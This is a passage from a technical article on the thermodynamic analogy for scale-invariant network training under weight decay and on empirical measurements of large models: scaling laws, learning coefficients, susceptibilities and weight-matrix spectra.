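(1 − ηλ)²r² + η²|g|².

Let M be the total noise variance, which is the variance of the batch gradient added up over all directions and measured at r = 1. If noise makes up most of the gradient, |g|² is M/r² on average. For small ηλ, each step then changes r² by about

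−2ηλr² + η²M/r².

The two terms cancel when

r⁴ = ηM/(2λ).

This balance is stable because the inward pull gets stronger and the outward push gets weaker as the weights get longer. If η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and M = 1, r⁴ settles at 100 and r at about 3.16. The gap between r⁴ and its final value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps in this example.

At the balance, each step turns w by about √(2ηλ) radians, here 0.01 radians or 0.6°. This angle doesn't depend on the noise, because noisier gradients also make the weights longer. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that Kosson and colleagues (2024) named this state rotational equilibrium. If each layer has its own normalisation, all the layers end up turning at the same rate, even if their gradients differ greatly in size.

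### From the balance to pV = RT

Sadrtdinov and colleagues match the quantities as follows.

| Gas | Network |
|---|---|
| Pressure p | λ |
| Volume V | r²/2 |
| Gas constant R | (d − 1)/2 |
| Temperature T | ησ²/(2r²), with σ² = M/(d − 1) |

The constant R corresponds to Nk in the gas law for N molecules. It depends on d − 1, the number of independent directions in which w can turn, and σ² is the noise variance in each direction. T is the training temperature from the last section, with η replaced by the effective learning rate η/r². The factor 1/r² appears because a longer weight vector has smaller gradients and also turns through a smaller angle for a step of a given length.

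Multiplying both sides of the balance by λ/(2r²) gives

½λr² = ηM/(4r²) = [(d − 1)/2] × ησ²/(2r²),

which is pV = RT. In the example, V is 5 and pV is 0.0005 × 5 = 0.0025. The right-hand side is 0.1/(4 × 10), also 0.0025.

Now raise the weight decay sixteenfold, to 0.008. The radius halves to 1.58 and the volume falls to a quarter. An ordinary gas held at a constant temperature would shrink to a sixteenth of its volume. The network shrinks less because weight decay also heats it. Shorter weights turn further at each step, so the effective learning rate rises fourfold, and T with it. In terms of the training settings,

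T = √(ηλσ²/[2(d − 1)]).

At a fixed learning rate, changing the weight decay λ therefore changes both the pressure and the temperature. Changing only the pressure requires adjusting the learning rate η as the weights change length, so that η/r² stays constant. The table compares the two ways of raising λ.

| | Original settings | 16λ, fixed η | 16λ, fixed η/r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure p | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
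| Radius r | 3.16 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Volume V | 5 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| pV and RT | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The last column follows Boyle's law, in which volume is inversely proportional to pressure at a fixed temperature.

### The role of entropy

So far, pV = RT only restates the formula for the radius. The comparison with a gas is more informative if T also determines how the weights spread out. Sadrtdinov and colleagues first assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction perpendicular to w. In the limit of small steps, the probability of finding the weights in a given direction is then proportional to e^(−L/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use for a system at a fixed temperature. If T is 0.001, for example, a direction with a loss 0.001 higher than another is e times less likely.

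Entropy S measures how widely the weights spread, as the average of −log of their probability density. Stretching a distribution from a sphere of radius 1 to one of radius r adds log r for each of the d − 1 directions, so

S = S₁ + (d − 1) log r,

where S₁ is the entropy on the unit sphere. With U as the average loss, the equilibrium state minimises the Gibbs energy, U − TS + pV. The part that depends on r is

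−T(d − 1) log r + ½λr².

Its first term decreases as the sphere grows, because the weights have more room, and its second is the usual weight decay penalty on large weights. Their sum is lowest where λr² = (d − 1)T, which is the gas law again. The pressure of an ideal gas arises in the same way, because the entropy of the gas grows with the logarithm of its volume.

The definition of volume is partly a choice. The surface area of the sphere, which grows as r^(d−1), would measure the space available to the weights more literally. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose r²/2 because the Gibbs energy is then lowest at the observed radius when the pressure is λ. The same definition works whether they fix the learning rate or the effective learning rate, which is some evidence that it isn't arbitrary.

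### A simulation with three weights

They first tested the theory on a system that meets the equal-noise assumption by construction. It has three weights and the loss 1 + μ·w/r, where μ is a fixed vector of length 1. The loss is zero when w points in the opposite direction to μ. They added equal random noise in both directions perpendicular to w and ran two million steps for each combination of 17 learning rates and 17 weight decays, all between 0.001 and 0.1.

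For this loss, statisticians already have formulas for the average loss and entropy of the Gibbs distribution. The simulated values closely matched these formulas, as did the radius. For each learning rate and weight decay, the researchers also calculated the Gibbs energy that every observed state would have at that temperature and pressure. The state that training had reached at those settings had the lowest Gibbs energy or came very close to it.

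The simulation also reproduced an adiabatic process, in which a gas changes volume without exchanging heat and, if the change is slow enough, keeps its entropy constant. At a fixed learning rate, changing the weight decay left the entropy unchanged. For example, multiplying the weight decay by sixteen halves the radius, which lowers the entropy by 2 log 2. It also raises the temperature fourfold, which spreads the directions more widely and raises the entropy by the same amount. This cancellation depends on the chosen loss. For other losses, the learning rate would have to change along with the weight decay to keep the entropy constant.

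Sadrtdinov and colleagues also trained networks on a sphere of fixed radius by restoring w to its original length after every step. This corresponds to a gas in a rigid tank. They measured the pressure as the weight decay that would have held the weights at that length, and this pressure agreed with the gas law.

### Tests on image classifiers

For a real network, they used a narrow version of ResNet-18, a residual convolutional network, with 43,692 trainable weights. They put batch normalisation after every convolutional layer and froze the final layer to make the network fully scale-invariant. They then trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Every batch contained 128 images drawn independently, so the noise did not cancel over a full pass through the data.

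The measured radius closely followed the formula except at large learning rates and weight decays, where it was too large. The formula leaves out the gradient of the loss on the full dataset, which also pushes the weights outwards. Including it gives

r⁴ = η(M + |∇L|²)/(2λ),

with both M and the gradient measured at r = 1. If the squared full gradient is 20% of M, the radius is about 5% larger. This correction brought the prediction closer to the measurements, particularly at large settings.

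They put the measured noise into the formula at each setting, so the test shows that the push and the pull balance, but not that λ and η alone predict the radius. The noise changed with the product ηλ, and at large settings this meant that raising η could, surprisingly, lower the temperature T. With λ = 0.1, T fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again as η increased further. The researchers suggest that the weights move to a different part of the loss landscape at such high settings.

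### Measuring entropy in 43,692 dimensions

Entropy was harder to measure. Sadrtdinov and colleagues saved the weights every 25 steps, kept the latest 1,000 copies and measured the distance from each copy to its nearest neighbour. These distances are larger when the copies are more spread out. They estimated the entropy as the average logarithm of the distances, multiplied by the number of dimensions, plus a constant.

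In high dimensions, this method has a bias of order N^(−2/d), where N is the number of copies and d is the number of dimensions. For N = 1,000 and d = 43,692, this factor is 0.9997, so 1,000 copies hardly reduce the bias. The estimates are therefore unreliable as absolute values. The researchers assume that the bias is about the same at every setting and use only the differences between estimates.

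They compared these differences with a Maxwell relation, one of a group of identities that physicists use to find changes in entropy from quantities that are easier to measure. For a gas at equilibrium, the slopes of the Gibbs energy with respect to temperature and pressure are −S and V. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so −∂S/∂p at fixed T equals ∂V/∂T at fixed p. For a network trained at a fixed learning rate, this becomes

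∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2.

In the narrow ResNet-18, raising η by 1% and lowering λ by 1% should therefore raise the entropy by about 218. The raw estimates were noisy, so the researchers fitted a quadratic function to them before calculating the slopes. The two sides of the relation then differed by at most 3%. The researchers repeated the test on CIFAR-100, on a smaller convolutional network, and with the effective learning rate held fixed. Training with a fixed effective learning rate has its own version of the relation. The table gives the largest error in each case.

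| Network and dataset | Fixed learning rate | Fixed effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 6.5% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 4.0% |

The two largest errors occurred near the edges of the tested range. The average errors in those two cases were 6.1% and 12.3%.

### The same relation without thermodynamics

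The Maxwell relation is weaker evidence for the gas theory than its accuracy suggests, because it follows directly from scale invariance. Suppose we repeat any training run with the same batches, but double the initial weights, multiply η by four and divide λ by four. The gradients are half as large and the learning rate is four times as high, so the gradient steps are twice as long. The product ηλ is unchanged, so weight decay removes the same fraction of the weights at each step. The second run therefore follows exactly the same path as the first, at twice the size.

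Its entropy is therefore higher by (d − 1) log 2, while log η has risen by log 4 and log λ has fallen by log 4. Repeating the argument with a very small change of scale gives the Maxwell relation. The argument requires the weights to have settled, but it doesn't require a temperature, a Gibbs distribution, equal noise or the same noise at every setting.

This symmetry also explains why the noise depended only on the product ηλ. It suggests that the errors in the table come mainly from the entropy estimates, the smoothing and runs that had not fully settled. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also attribute the errors to variation in the noise, but their derivation shows that the relation still holds when the noise depends on ηλ.

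The gas theory predicts that training minimises the Gibbs energy and that entropy stays constant in an adiabatic process. Checking these predictions would test the theory more directly, but the researchers could not do so on neural networks because both checks require the energy of the weights, which is no longer the training loss when the noise differs between directions.

### Unequal noise and circulating weights

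The noise in real networks differs between directions, so no single temperature relates the spread of the weights to the loss. Suppose the loss has the same curvature in two directions, but the noise variance is four times as large in one of them. A Gibbs distribution can still describe the weights if an energy with a quarter of the curvature in the noisier direction replaces the loss.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, call this energy the implicit potential, Φ. They prove, under assumptions about the stationary distribution, that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and does not depend on the weights. In their small image classifiers, the noise covered only 0.3–2% of the possible directions, and its strength varied widely among those.

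Φ has no known formula for most networks. Chaudhari and Soatto define it as −T log ρ, where ρ is the stationary distribution, so every stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution for some Φ. Training then minimises the corresponding free energy by definition. This is informative only if the same Φ still gives the stationary distribution after the learning rate or batch size changes, which they argue it does.

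Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate. In a valley that is steep from north to south and shallow from east to west, the noise might push the weights only to the north-east or south-west. After a push to the north-east, the weights slide quickly south to the valley floor, then drift slowly west to the minimum. After a push to the south-west, they slide north, then drift east. Both loops run clockwise, so on average the weights keep circulating even after their distribution has stopped changing.

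A gas at equilibrium, such as one in a sealed tank at a uniform temperature, has no such circulation because every kind of motion in it is as common as its reverse. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, also conclude that SGD with unequal noise need not have an equilibrium description. Under Chaudhari and Soatto's assumptions, the circulation leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so an entropy measurement could not detect it.

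They looked for loops by training a small fully connected network on reduced images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. After discarding the first 1,000 passes, they found slow, wave-like components in the motion of the weights, and correlations that lasted far longer than they would under random jitter. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the waves had no sharp frequency and slow drift along flat directions could also have kept the weights correlated for a long time.

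### Networks that never settle

Real networks usually have some weights that are not scale-invariant. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a more realistic ResNet-18 in which 1,600 of the 176,152 weights, or 0.9%, were not scale-invariant. The radius was consistently larger than predicted, because the gradients were no longer exactly perpendicular to the weights. The Maxwell relation still held to within 8.6%.

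A more serious problem arises when a network is large enough to fit every training image. Training then approaches weights that work well for every batch, so the noise fades. In a wider ResNet-18, the loss, radius and noise settled only at the three highest effective learning rates tested. At lower rates, the loss and the noise kept falling after about 10,000 steps. The temperature was falling towards zero, and the radius eventually began to shrink because the outward push had weakened. The main experiments used a narrow network partly to avoid this. The gas law therefore applies best to networks too small to memorise their training data, or to training too noisy to let them memorise it.

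### Adaptive optimisers and falling learning rates

Developers train most language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. It divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so noisier gradients hardly lengthen the steps. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the length of a matrix with K × C weights then settles near

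r = √(KCη/λ).

Increasing the weight decay by a factor of sixteen now shortens the weights by a factor of four, compared with a factor of two under SGD. The relative size of each step still depends only on ηλ. The product λr²/2 depends on the learning rate and the size of the matrix, but not on the weight decay, and this relationship again resembles Boyle's law. The resemblance does not show that the directions of the weights follow a Gibbs distribution at a temperature proportional to η.

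The geometry is also less exact, because rescaling the gradient separately for each weight makes the step no longer perpendicular to w. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) restores the right angle by measuring lengths with the same rescaling, but assumes that the rescaling is steady and the optimiser uses no momentum. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives an equilibrium radius for both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The paper's theorem assumes constant settings, and the two optimisers can turn the weights by different angles per step. *Towards Guided Descent* explains that if weight decay is added to the gradient, Adam rescales the decay too, which upsets the balance between layers.

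The balance between push and pull therefore holds well beyond plain SGD, if training lasts long enough. With AdamW, the gap between r² and its final value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ) steps. For η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, that is about 8,300 steps, so a run of 10,000 steps would close only about 70% of the gap. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) finds that the balance explains the size of the weights late in training, but not an earlier peak.

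Lowering the learning rate makes the weights even slower to adjust. In the SGD example, suppose η falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The temperature drops tenfold at once, because r has not had time to change. The weights then shrink towards a new radius of 1.78, but the gap in r⁴ now takes 50,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. As the weights shrink, the temperature climbs back to about 32% of its original value. A run that ends soon after the drop finishes much colder than the gas law predicts.

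*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) observed this kind of lag with Muon. The equilibrium formula predicted the size of the weights until about 300,000 steps, when the learning rate had become too low for the weights to keep up. Sadrtdinov and colleagues hope that Maxwell relations will help developers plan how to lower the learning rate. But these relations compare settled states, so they can't describe a schedule that changes the learning rate faster than the weights can respond.

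### A real gas

Engineers describe a real gas by multiplying the right side of the ideal gas law by a compressibility factor Z, which gives pV = ZRT. Z is 1 for an ideal gas and varies with pressure and temperature for a real one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest a similar factor for networks whose total noise varies with the training settings. If the noise at some setting were 1.5 times a chosen reference value, Z would be 1.5.

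The scaling symmetry should make this factor simpler than it is for a gas. In a fully scale-invariant network that has settled, the noise depends only on the effective learning rate, so one series of measurements at different effective learning rates would give Z for every weight decay. A developer could use the resulting curve to predict the radius at new settings without measuring the noise again. The curve would still be specific to one architecture, dataset and batch size, because no theory yet derives the noise from them. By contrast, each correction in the van der Waals equation for gases has a known physical cause.

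## Quantities measured on large trained networks

Researchers have to measure most properties of large language models because the data and architecture are too complex for the calculations that work on small networks. They have looked for laws governing the loss, how much the weights can change around a good solution without significantly raising the loss, and the spectra of weight matrices.

### The loss as a function of size and data

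A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on N, the number of weights and biases outside the layers that turn tokens into numbers, and on D, the number of training tokens. Their transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and biases, and their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. With ample data, the loss followed

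L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076,

so doubling the size of the model lowered the loss by about 5%. When data was the bottleneck, the loss followed a similar power law in D with an exponent of 0.095.

The shape of the network had very little effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 layers of width 1,600. The ratio of depth to width, which controls the fluctuations in an untrained network, differs about twentyfold between these two models.

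Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their relations might be analogues of the ideal gas law, because they connect macroscopic properties without most of the microscopic details. The weak dependence on network shape supports the analogy. But Boltzmann's constant is the same for every gas, whereas the constant 8.8 × 10¹³ depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and they say it has no fundamental meaning. The formula is therefore more like an equation of state measured for one particular fluid. They had not derived it, and hoped that someone would find a "statistical mechanics" from which it could be derived.

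A pure power law must also fail eventually, because it falls to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their own laws would contradict one another at about 10¹² weights and a loss of about 1.7 nats, though they considered these numbers very uncertain. The contradiction arose because they expected the most efficient training to use data that grew only slowly with computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They also added a constant for the unpredictable part of the text:

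L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

This is the Chinchilla formula, named after the model they trained to test their results.

### One prediction

The published constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a figure and obtained

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone raises the last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20. The new constants give a best ratio of about 20.

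Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the new formula gives

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model four times as large with a quarter of the data would take the same number. The predicted loss is 1.992 for that model and 1.994 for one with a quarter of the original size and four times the original data. Three numbers known before training starts (N, D and the cost per operation) are enough to choose a model's size.

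The constant E is less certain than the predicted loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.921, only 0.05 lower, although their value of E is 0.12 lower. The two fits give almost the same total loss but split it differently between the unpredictable part and the part that more training could remove. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a more extreme case from 117 models trained on computer programs. The Chinchilla formula put the irreducible loss at 0.22 nats, while another formula that fit slightly better put it at zero. So E depends on the chosen formula and is not a reliable measurement of the entropy of a language.

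### Tests beyond the fitted range

Scaling laws are most useful when they predict models much larger than the ones used to fit them. Marin, an open research project, published a forecast of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the series. The large run used over 300 times as much computation as any run in the fit. Similar laws hold outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle collisions, and its predictions for five larger models were accurate to within 0.66%, at up to 113 times the computation of the fitted models.

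Because most of the loss is irreducible, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. Under the constants estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, lowering the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 1% takes about twice the computation.

Success also depends on the formula and on the fitting. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller Delphi runs and missed the seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found one reason why the formula can fail. Its separate terms for N and D imply that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In their measurements, larger models gained more from extra data, so the formula made errors of several per cent for small models with a lot of data and large models with little. They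 added one exponent k that joins the terms:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

The table compares average errors on runs with both larger models and more data than any run used in the fit. The Farseer formula, from *Predictable Scale* (2025), lets the data exponent vary with model size.

| Formula | Farseer runs | SK-Grid runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.46% | 5.17% |
| Farseer | 2.43% | 3.98% |
| Skaling | 2.31% | 0.70% |

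The extra exponent helped greatly on one collection but hardly at all on the other, and the SK-Grid column contains only three large runs. The original Farseer paper reported a much bigger advantage for its formula, with an average error of 0.50% compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla. Videau and colleagues fitted every formula with the same procedure, so part of that advantage may have come from how the earlier paper fitted the formulas.

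Even with the formula settled, the runs may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published collections of runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data, fits of equal quality gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference came from poor fitting, since the standard method missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. A forecast should therefore include the range of predictions from all the good fits.

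### Competing accounts of the exponents

One account starts from the strength of the patterns in the data. Zhang, in *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*, describes a solvable model in which a wide network with frozen random features learns from a teacher. The variance of the inputs along their i-th strongest direction falls as 1/i^(1+s), where s is a positive constant. If the network captures roughly the N strongest directions, its remaining error is the sum of the rest,

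1/(N+1)^(1+s) + 1/(N+2)^(1+s) + … ≈ 1/(sN^s).

A power law in the data thus becomes a power law in the loss. The loss stays the same if N and the number of training examples are swapped. Zhang derives the full result by averaging over the weights, which affect the loss only through the features. This gives an effective theory of the features alone.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) give a second account with the same mathematics but a different mechanism. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, starting with the most common, and that the i-th most common skill matters for a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/i^(1+s). Adding these fractions over the unlearned skills gives the same sum as in the first account, so we can't tell from a straight line on a logarithmic plot which account is right.

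Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, make a more testable proposal. They argue that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. Two tokens that are n places apart are correlated, with a strength that falls as n^−β. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlation is about 1/√P, so the model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^−β equals 1/√P. This gives a horizon of

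n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

The uncertainty about the next token falls with the number of previous tokens the model can use, and its excess over the limiting value shrinks as n^−γ. Substituting the horizon gives a loss that falls as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both exponents come from separate measurements, so the theory has no free parameters left to fit. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data extends the horizon 3.7-fold and removes about 35% of the excess loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained on different amounts of each dataset had learning curves compatible with these values. The losses for different context lengths n also fell on a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

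The prediction is not entirely independent of trained networks. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from the losses of their best-trained models, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and process over 100,000 at a time. The exponents aren't comparable with the 0.366 in the Chinchilla formula, because that value depends on how much irreducible loss the fit subtracts.

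The accounts disagree about whether scaling laws depend on feature learning. Zhang argues that to a first approximation they do not, because frozen random features already produce them. Cagnetta and colleagues expect fixed kernels to have much worse exponents on language, because the number of possible contexts grows quickly with their length. Comparing trained transformers with fixed kernels on the same natural text would test this.

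### What the average loss hides

A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 barely affects the average loss. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.1, its overall loss falls by only about 0.0005 nats, far less than the error in the forecasts above. Kaplan and colleagues similarly noted that an economy's smooth growth doesn't show which technologies caused it.

The way a test is scored can also turn smooth progress into a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time passes 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. Marin Community reports this pattern in the smaller Delphi models, whose test scores stayed near chance while the probabilities of the right answers improved smoothly. To forecast scores, the team predicts these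 probabilities, then uses other models to convert them into scores.

Progress also differs between kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 transformers and fitted a power law to the performance gap between two kinds of text, separating the initial gap from its rate of change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas fits every test, and trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski (2026) is more optimistic, having fitted laws directly to test accuracy using models with up to 17 billion weights and extrapolated them to a training budget 6.7 times as large. Particular abilities may therefore follow their own laws, but the constants in those laws are not given by the overall loss.

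### The learning coefficient

Two networks with the same loss can differ in how precisely their weights have to be set. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss lies less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

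For a single weight with loss w², the condition w² < ε allows values between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. For loss w⁴, V = 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making the allowed loss 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval 100-fold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, but its sharpness is the same as for w⁴, because the curvature at the minimum is zero in both cases.

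With d independent weights and a quadratic loss, λ is d/2. In general it is at most d/2 and can be much smaller when the loss is flat in many directions, so it works as an effective count of weights. Unlike the sum of squared weights, λ does not change when a ReLU neuron is rescaled.

The learning coefficient matters because it appears in a proven law. Bayesian inference gives each set of weights a probability proportional to e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is their average loss, if all weights were equally plausible beforehand. The total for one weight with loss w² is

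∫ e^(−nw²) dw = √(π/n).

Minus the logarithm of this total is ½ log n plus a constant. For w⁴ it is ¼ log n plus a constant. In general, a region of weights with lowest loss L₀ has a free energy of approximately

F = nL₀ + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. The first term rewards a good fit and the second rewards volume.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and a learning coefficient of 100, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a learning coefficient of 150. With 20,000 examples, the second region's better fit lowers its free energy by 200 relative to the first, but its smaller volume raises it by 495, so Bayesian learning favors the first region. It favors the second once the number of examples exceeds about 54,500. Bayesian learning can therefore jump from a simpler, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one as the data grows.

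### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a language model. Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed an estimate that needs only samples of weights near the trained ones. A program starts from the trained weights w* and makes small steps like those of SGD, with extra random noise, so that it visits nearby weights with a probability proportional to e^(−L/T). The temperature T is usually set to (log n)/n. The estimate is

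λ ≈ [⟨L⟩ − L(w*)]/T.

For the loss w², the average loss under this distribution is T/2, which gives a learning coefficient of 1/2. For w⁴, the average is T/4, which gives 1/4. By the same formula, a gas of N single atoms, whose energy is (3/2)NkT, would have a learning coefficient of 3N/2.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep networks without nonlinearities, for which the exact answer is known. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then tracked the estimate while training a small transformer with two attention layers and about three million weights. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into stages and found that these stages matched changes in behaviour. The model first learned which tokens often follow one another, then common longer phrases. Next it developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, then heads that continue a sequence by finding an earlier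 copy of it. The loss fell throughout, while the estimate mostly rose. The estimate fell slightly as the previous-token heads formed, a change that could not have been detected from the loss alone.

### Doubts about the estimates

A large network has too many nearby weights for the sampler to explore fully, so a weak spring usually holds it near w*. The spring affects the result. If c is the stiffness of the spring, a direction with curvature h contributes

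½ × h/(h + cT)

to the estimate. Sharp directions contribute almost 1/2, and directions much flatter than cT contribute almost nothing. The sampler therefore counts the directions with a curvature above a threshold that the researcher chose, whereas the definition of λ takes the limit of ever smaller losses.

For example, with a million training examples and c = 100, the threshold is about 0.0014, and a direction with a curvature of 0.01 contributes 0.44. Rescaling the neuron to make the weight ten times as large makes the curvature 100 times smaller. The direction then contributes only 0.03, although the function hasn't changed and the true contribution is still 1/2. Comparing checkpoints of one training run is safer than comparing networks with very different weight scales, though the scale may drift during a run too.

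The estimate also assumes that w* is at least a local minimum. During training it usually isn't, and the sampler may find lower losses nearby, which can make the estimate negative. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested samplers on networks with known learning coefficients and found that rescaling the steps for each weight, as RMSProp does, worked best. This result makes the estimates more trustworthy, but there are no exact values to check them against for nonlinear networks.

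A more basic doubt is whether the free energy formula applies to these measurements. The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning as the number of examples grows, while Hoogland and colleagues measured a network over the steps of gradient descent. The stages they found are consistent with a trade-off between fit and volume, but the theorem doesn't predict when the stages occur.

### Susceptibilities

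A single number for the whole network can't tell us which part of it changed. Baker and colleagues (2025) borrowed a more detailed measurement from physics, the susceptibility, which says how much a property of a material responds to a small outside influence. For a network, the influence is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more legal text. If the change adds a small multiple of ΔL to the loss, the average of any quantity φ responds at the rate

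χ = −[⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩]/T.

The right-hand side uses only samples from the unchanged network, so evaluating it requires no retraining. For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and loss ½hw², and the new data add −δw to the loss, where δ is small. The minimum moves from 0 to δ/h. In the formula, φ = w and ΔL = −w. The variance of w around the old minimum, ⟨w²⟩, is T/h, so χ is 1/h, which gives the same shift.

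Baker and colleagues chose φ to measure the loss when only one attention head's weights vary. In a transformer with three million weights, they computed χ for each head and many kinds of text. Heads with similar functions had similar responses, and the heads that continue repeated sequences separated from those that handle common phrases. Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked these responses through training and found, among other structures, a group of responses connected with counting spaces. Gordon and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They sorted tokens by the responses those tokens caused and reported about 500 interpretable groups, covering grammar, program code and mathematical notation.

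Researchers use susceptibilities to work back from a network's macroscopic responses towards its parts, the reverse of an effective theory's usual direction. Problems with the sampler also affect the susceptibilities, which predict only the first-order response to a small change in the data. A large change could move the weights to a region the samples don't cover.

### The spectra of weight matrices

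Sampling requires training data, which many developers don't publish. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney looked for signs of quality in the weights alone. They take the matrix W of weights between two layers and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which W stretches its inputs. In a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000, nearly all of them lie between 0 and 4. Training adds larger ones, and in many well-trained networks their density falls roughly as a power law,

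ρ(x) ∝ x^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one in ten eigenvalues in the tail is more than ten times the smallest one there, compared with one in a thousand if α is 4.

To fit α, a program chooses a cutoff x_min, takes the k eigenvalues above it and calculates

α = 1 + k/[log(x₁/x_min) + … + log(x_k/x_min)].

The fitting procedure tries many cutoffs and keeps the one at which the power law fits best. With 100 eigenvalues in the tail and an α of 3, the standard error of α is about 0.2, even if the power law is exactly right and the cutoff is known.

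Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) tested the exponent α on hundreds of published image and language models. Measures based on the size of the weights ranked well-trained models of similar design quite well, but often failed to distinguish well-trained models from badly trained ones. Measures based on α did better at both tasks, and a developer can compute them for any downloaded model without training or test data.

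A ranking across published models may reflect differences in their depth, data or training method. Martin and Mahoney found a clear case of this in 2021 among models from a contest on predicting test accuracy. Among models of the same depth, α tracked the effect of changing the training settings, but it could perform poorly when they pooled models of different depths. Measures of weight size did well on the pooled models but badly at a fixed depth. In both cases, a developer could not use the overall correlation to predict the effect of changing one setting.

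Hu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the shape of the matrix also affects the spectrum. In a random 4,000 × 1,000 matrix with entries of variance 1/4,000, the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25, compared with 0 and 4 for a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix with the same variance. Two layers can therefore have different values of α because of their shapes rather than their training. Hu and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging over smaller blocks of each matrix that all have the same proportions.

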